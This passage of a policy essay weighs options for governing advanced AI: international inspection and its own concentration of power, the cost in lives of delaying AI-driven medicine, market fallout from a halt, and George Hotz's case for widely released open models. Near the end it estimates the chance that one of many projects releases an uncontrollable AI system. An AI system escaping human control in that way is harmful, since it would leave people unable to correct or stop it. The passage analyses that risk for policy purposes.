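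Enforcement also gives power to the enforcers. Officials who can enter any data centre and halt any training run would know more about dangerous AI than almost anyone, and could shut down a rival's project while secretly continuing their own. People who fear concentration of power have as much reason to worry about this as about the ambitions of a chief executive. The Toda Peace Institute, a peace research group, proposes giving the authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a body that works alongside the United Nations and has wider legitimacy than a coalition of democracies. More countries would then watch the inspectors, but they would also have more opportunities to block an inspection, and decisions need to be quick because a forbidden training run may finish in weeks.

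Slowing down would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Gould and Bostock attribute a 126-day delay to a 60-day wait, and about 21 million people die every 126 days. If AI medicine arriving that much earlier would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the wait would lead to about 2 million deaths. To save as many among 8 billion people, it would have to lower p by roughly 0.03 percentage points. A short delay is therefore easy to justify if people use the time well. On the same assumptions, a 20-year halt would lead to about 124 million deaths and would have to lower p by about 1.6 points.

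A long halt would also hurt investors. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a government that announced a halt might have to deal with a financial crisis as well.

### Spreading AI instead of restraining it

George Hotz would solve the problem of power in the opposite way. AI Productivity's *George Hotz Argues Closed-Source AI Creates a New Feudal Class System* summarises an essay in which he argues that the structure of the leading companies concentrates computing power, talent and decisions about who may use AI, regardless of who runs the companies. He proposes a "free technical order" with several competing families of models, affordable hardware, and AI that people run on their own machines. Users would have the right to inspect and modify the AI, and to build their own versions.

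The summary's author objects that a medieval serf could not change lords, whereas a customer can switch from ChatGPT to Claude in half a minute. That is true today, but switching would be little help if all the companies wanted the same thing, or if one got far enough ahead to ignore the rest. Hotz's emphasis on hardware is sensible for the same reason, since free model weights are no use to someone who can't afford the chips to run them.

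Wide release of capable AI would protect people against a dictator or a monopoly in a way that no inspector can, because people with their own AI would not have to trust whoever enforces the rules. They might also use it to defend themselves against other people's AI. But wide release does much less to prevent loss of control. If each of a thousand independent projects had a 0.1% chance of releasing a system that nobody could stop, the chance that at least one did so would be about 63%. Wide release is also very hard to reverse, while a government that restrains a model now can still allow its release later.

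A limit could preserve some of what Hotz wants. Governments could leave models below the threshold open to everyone and inspect only the few projects above it. Ordinary people would still have AI they controlled themselves, but the most capable systems would belong to whoever had permission to build them.
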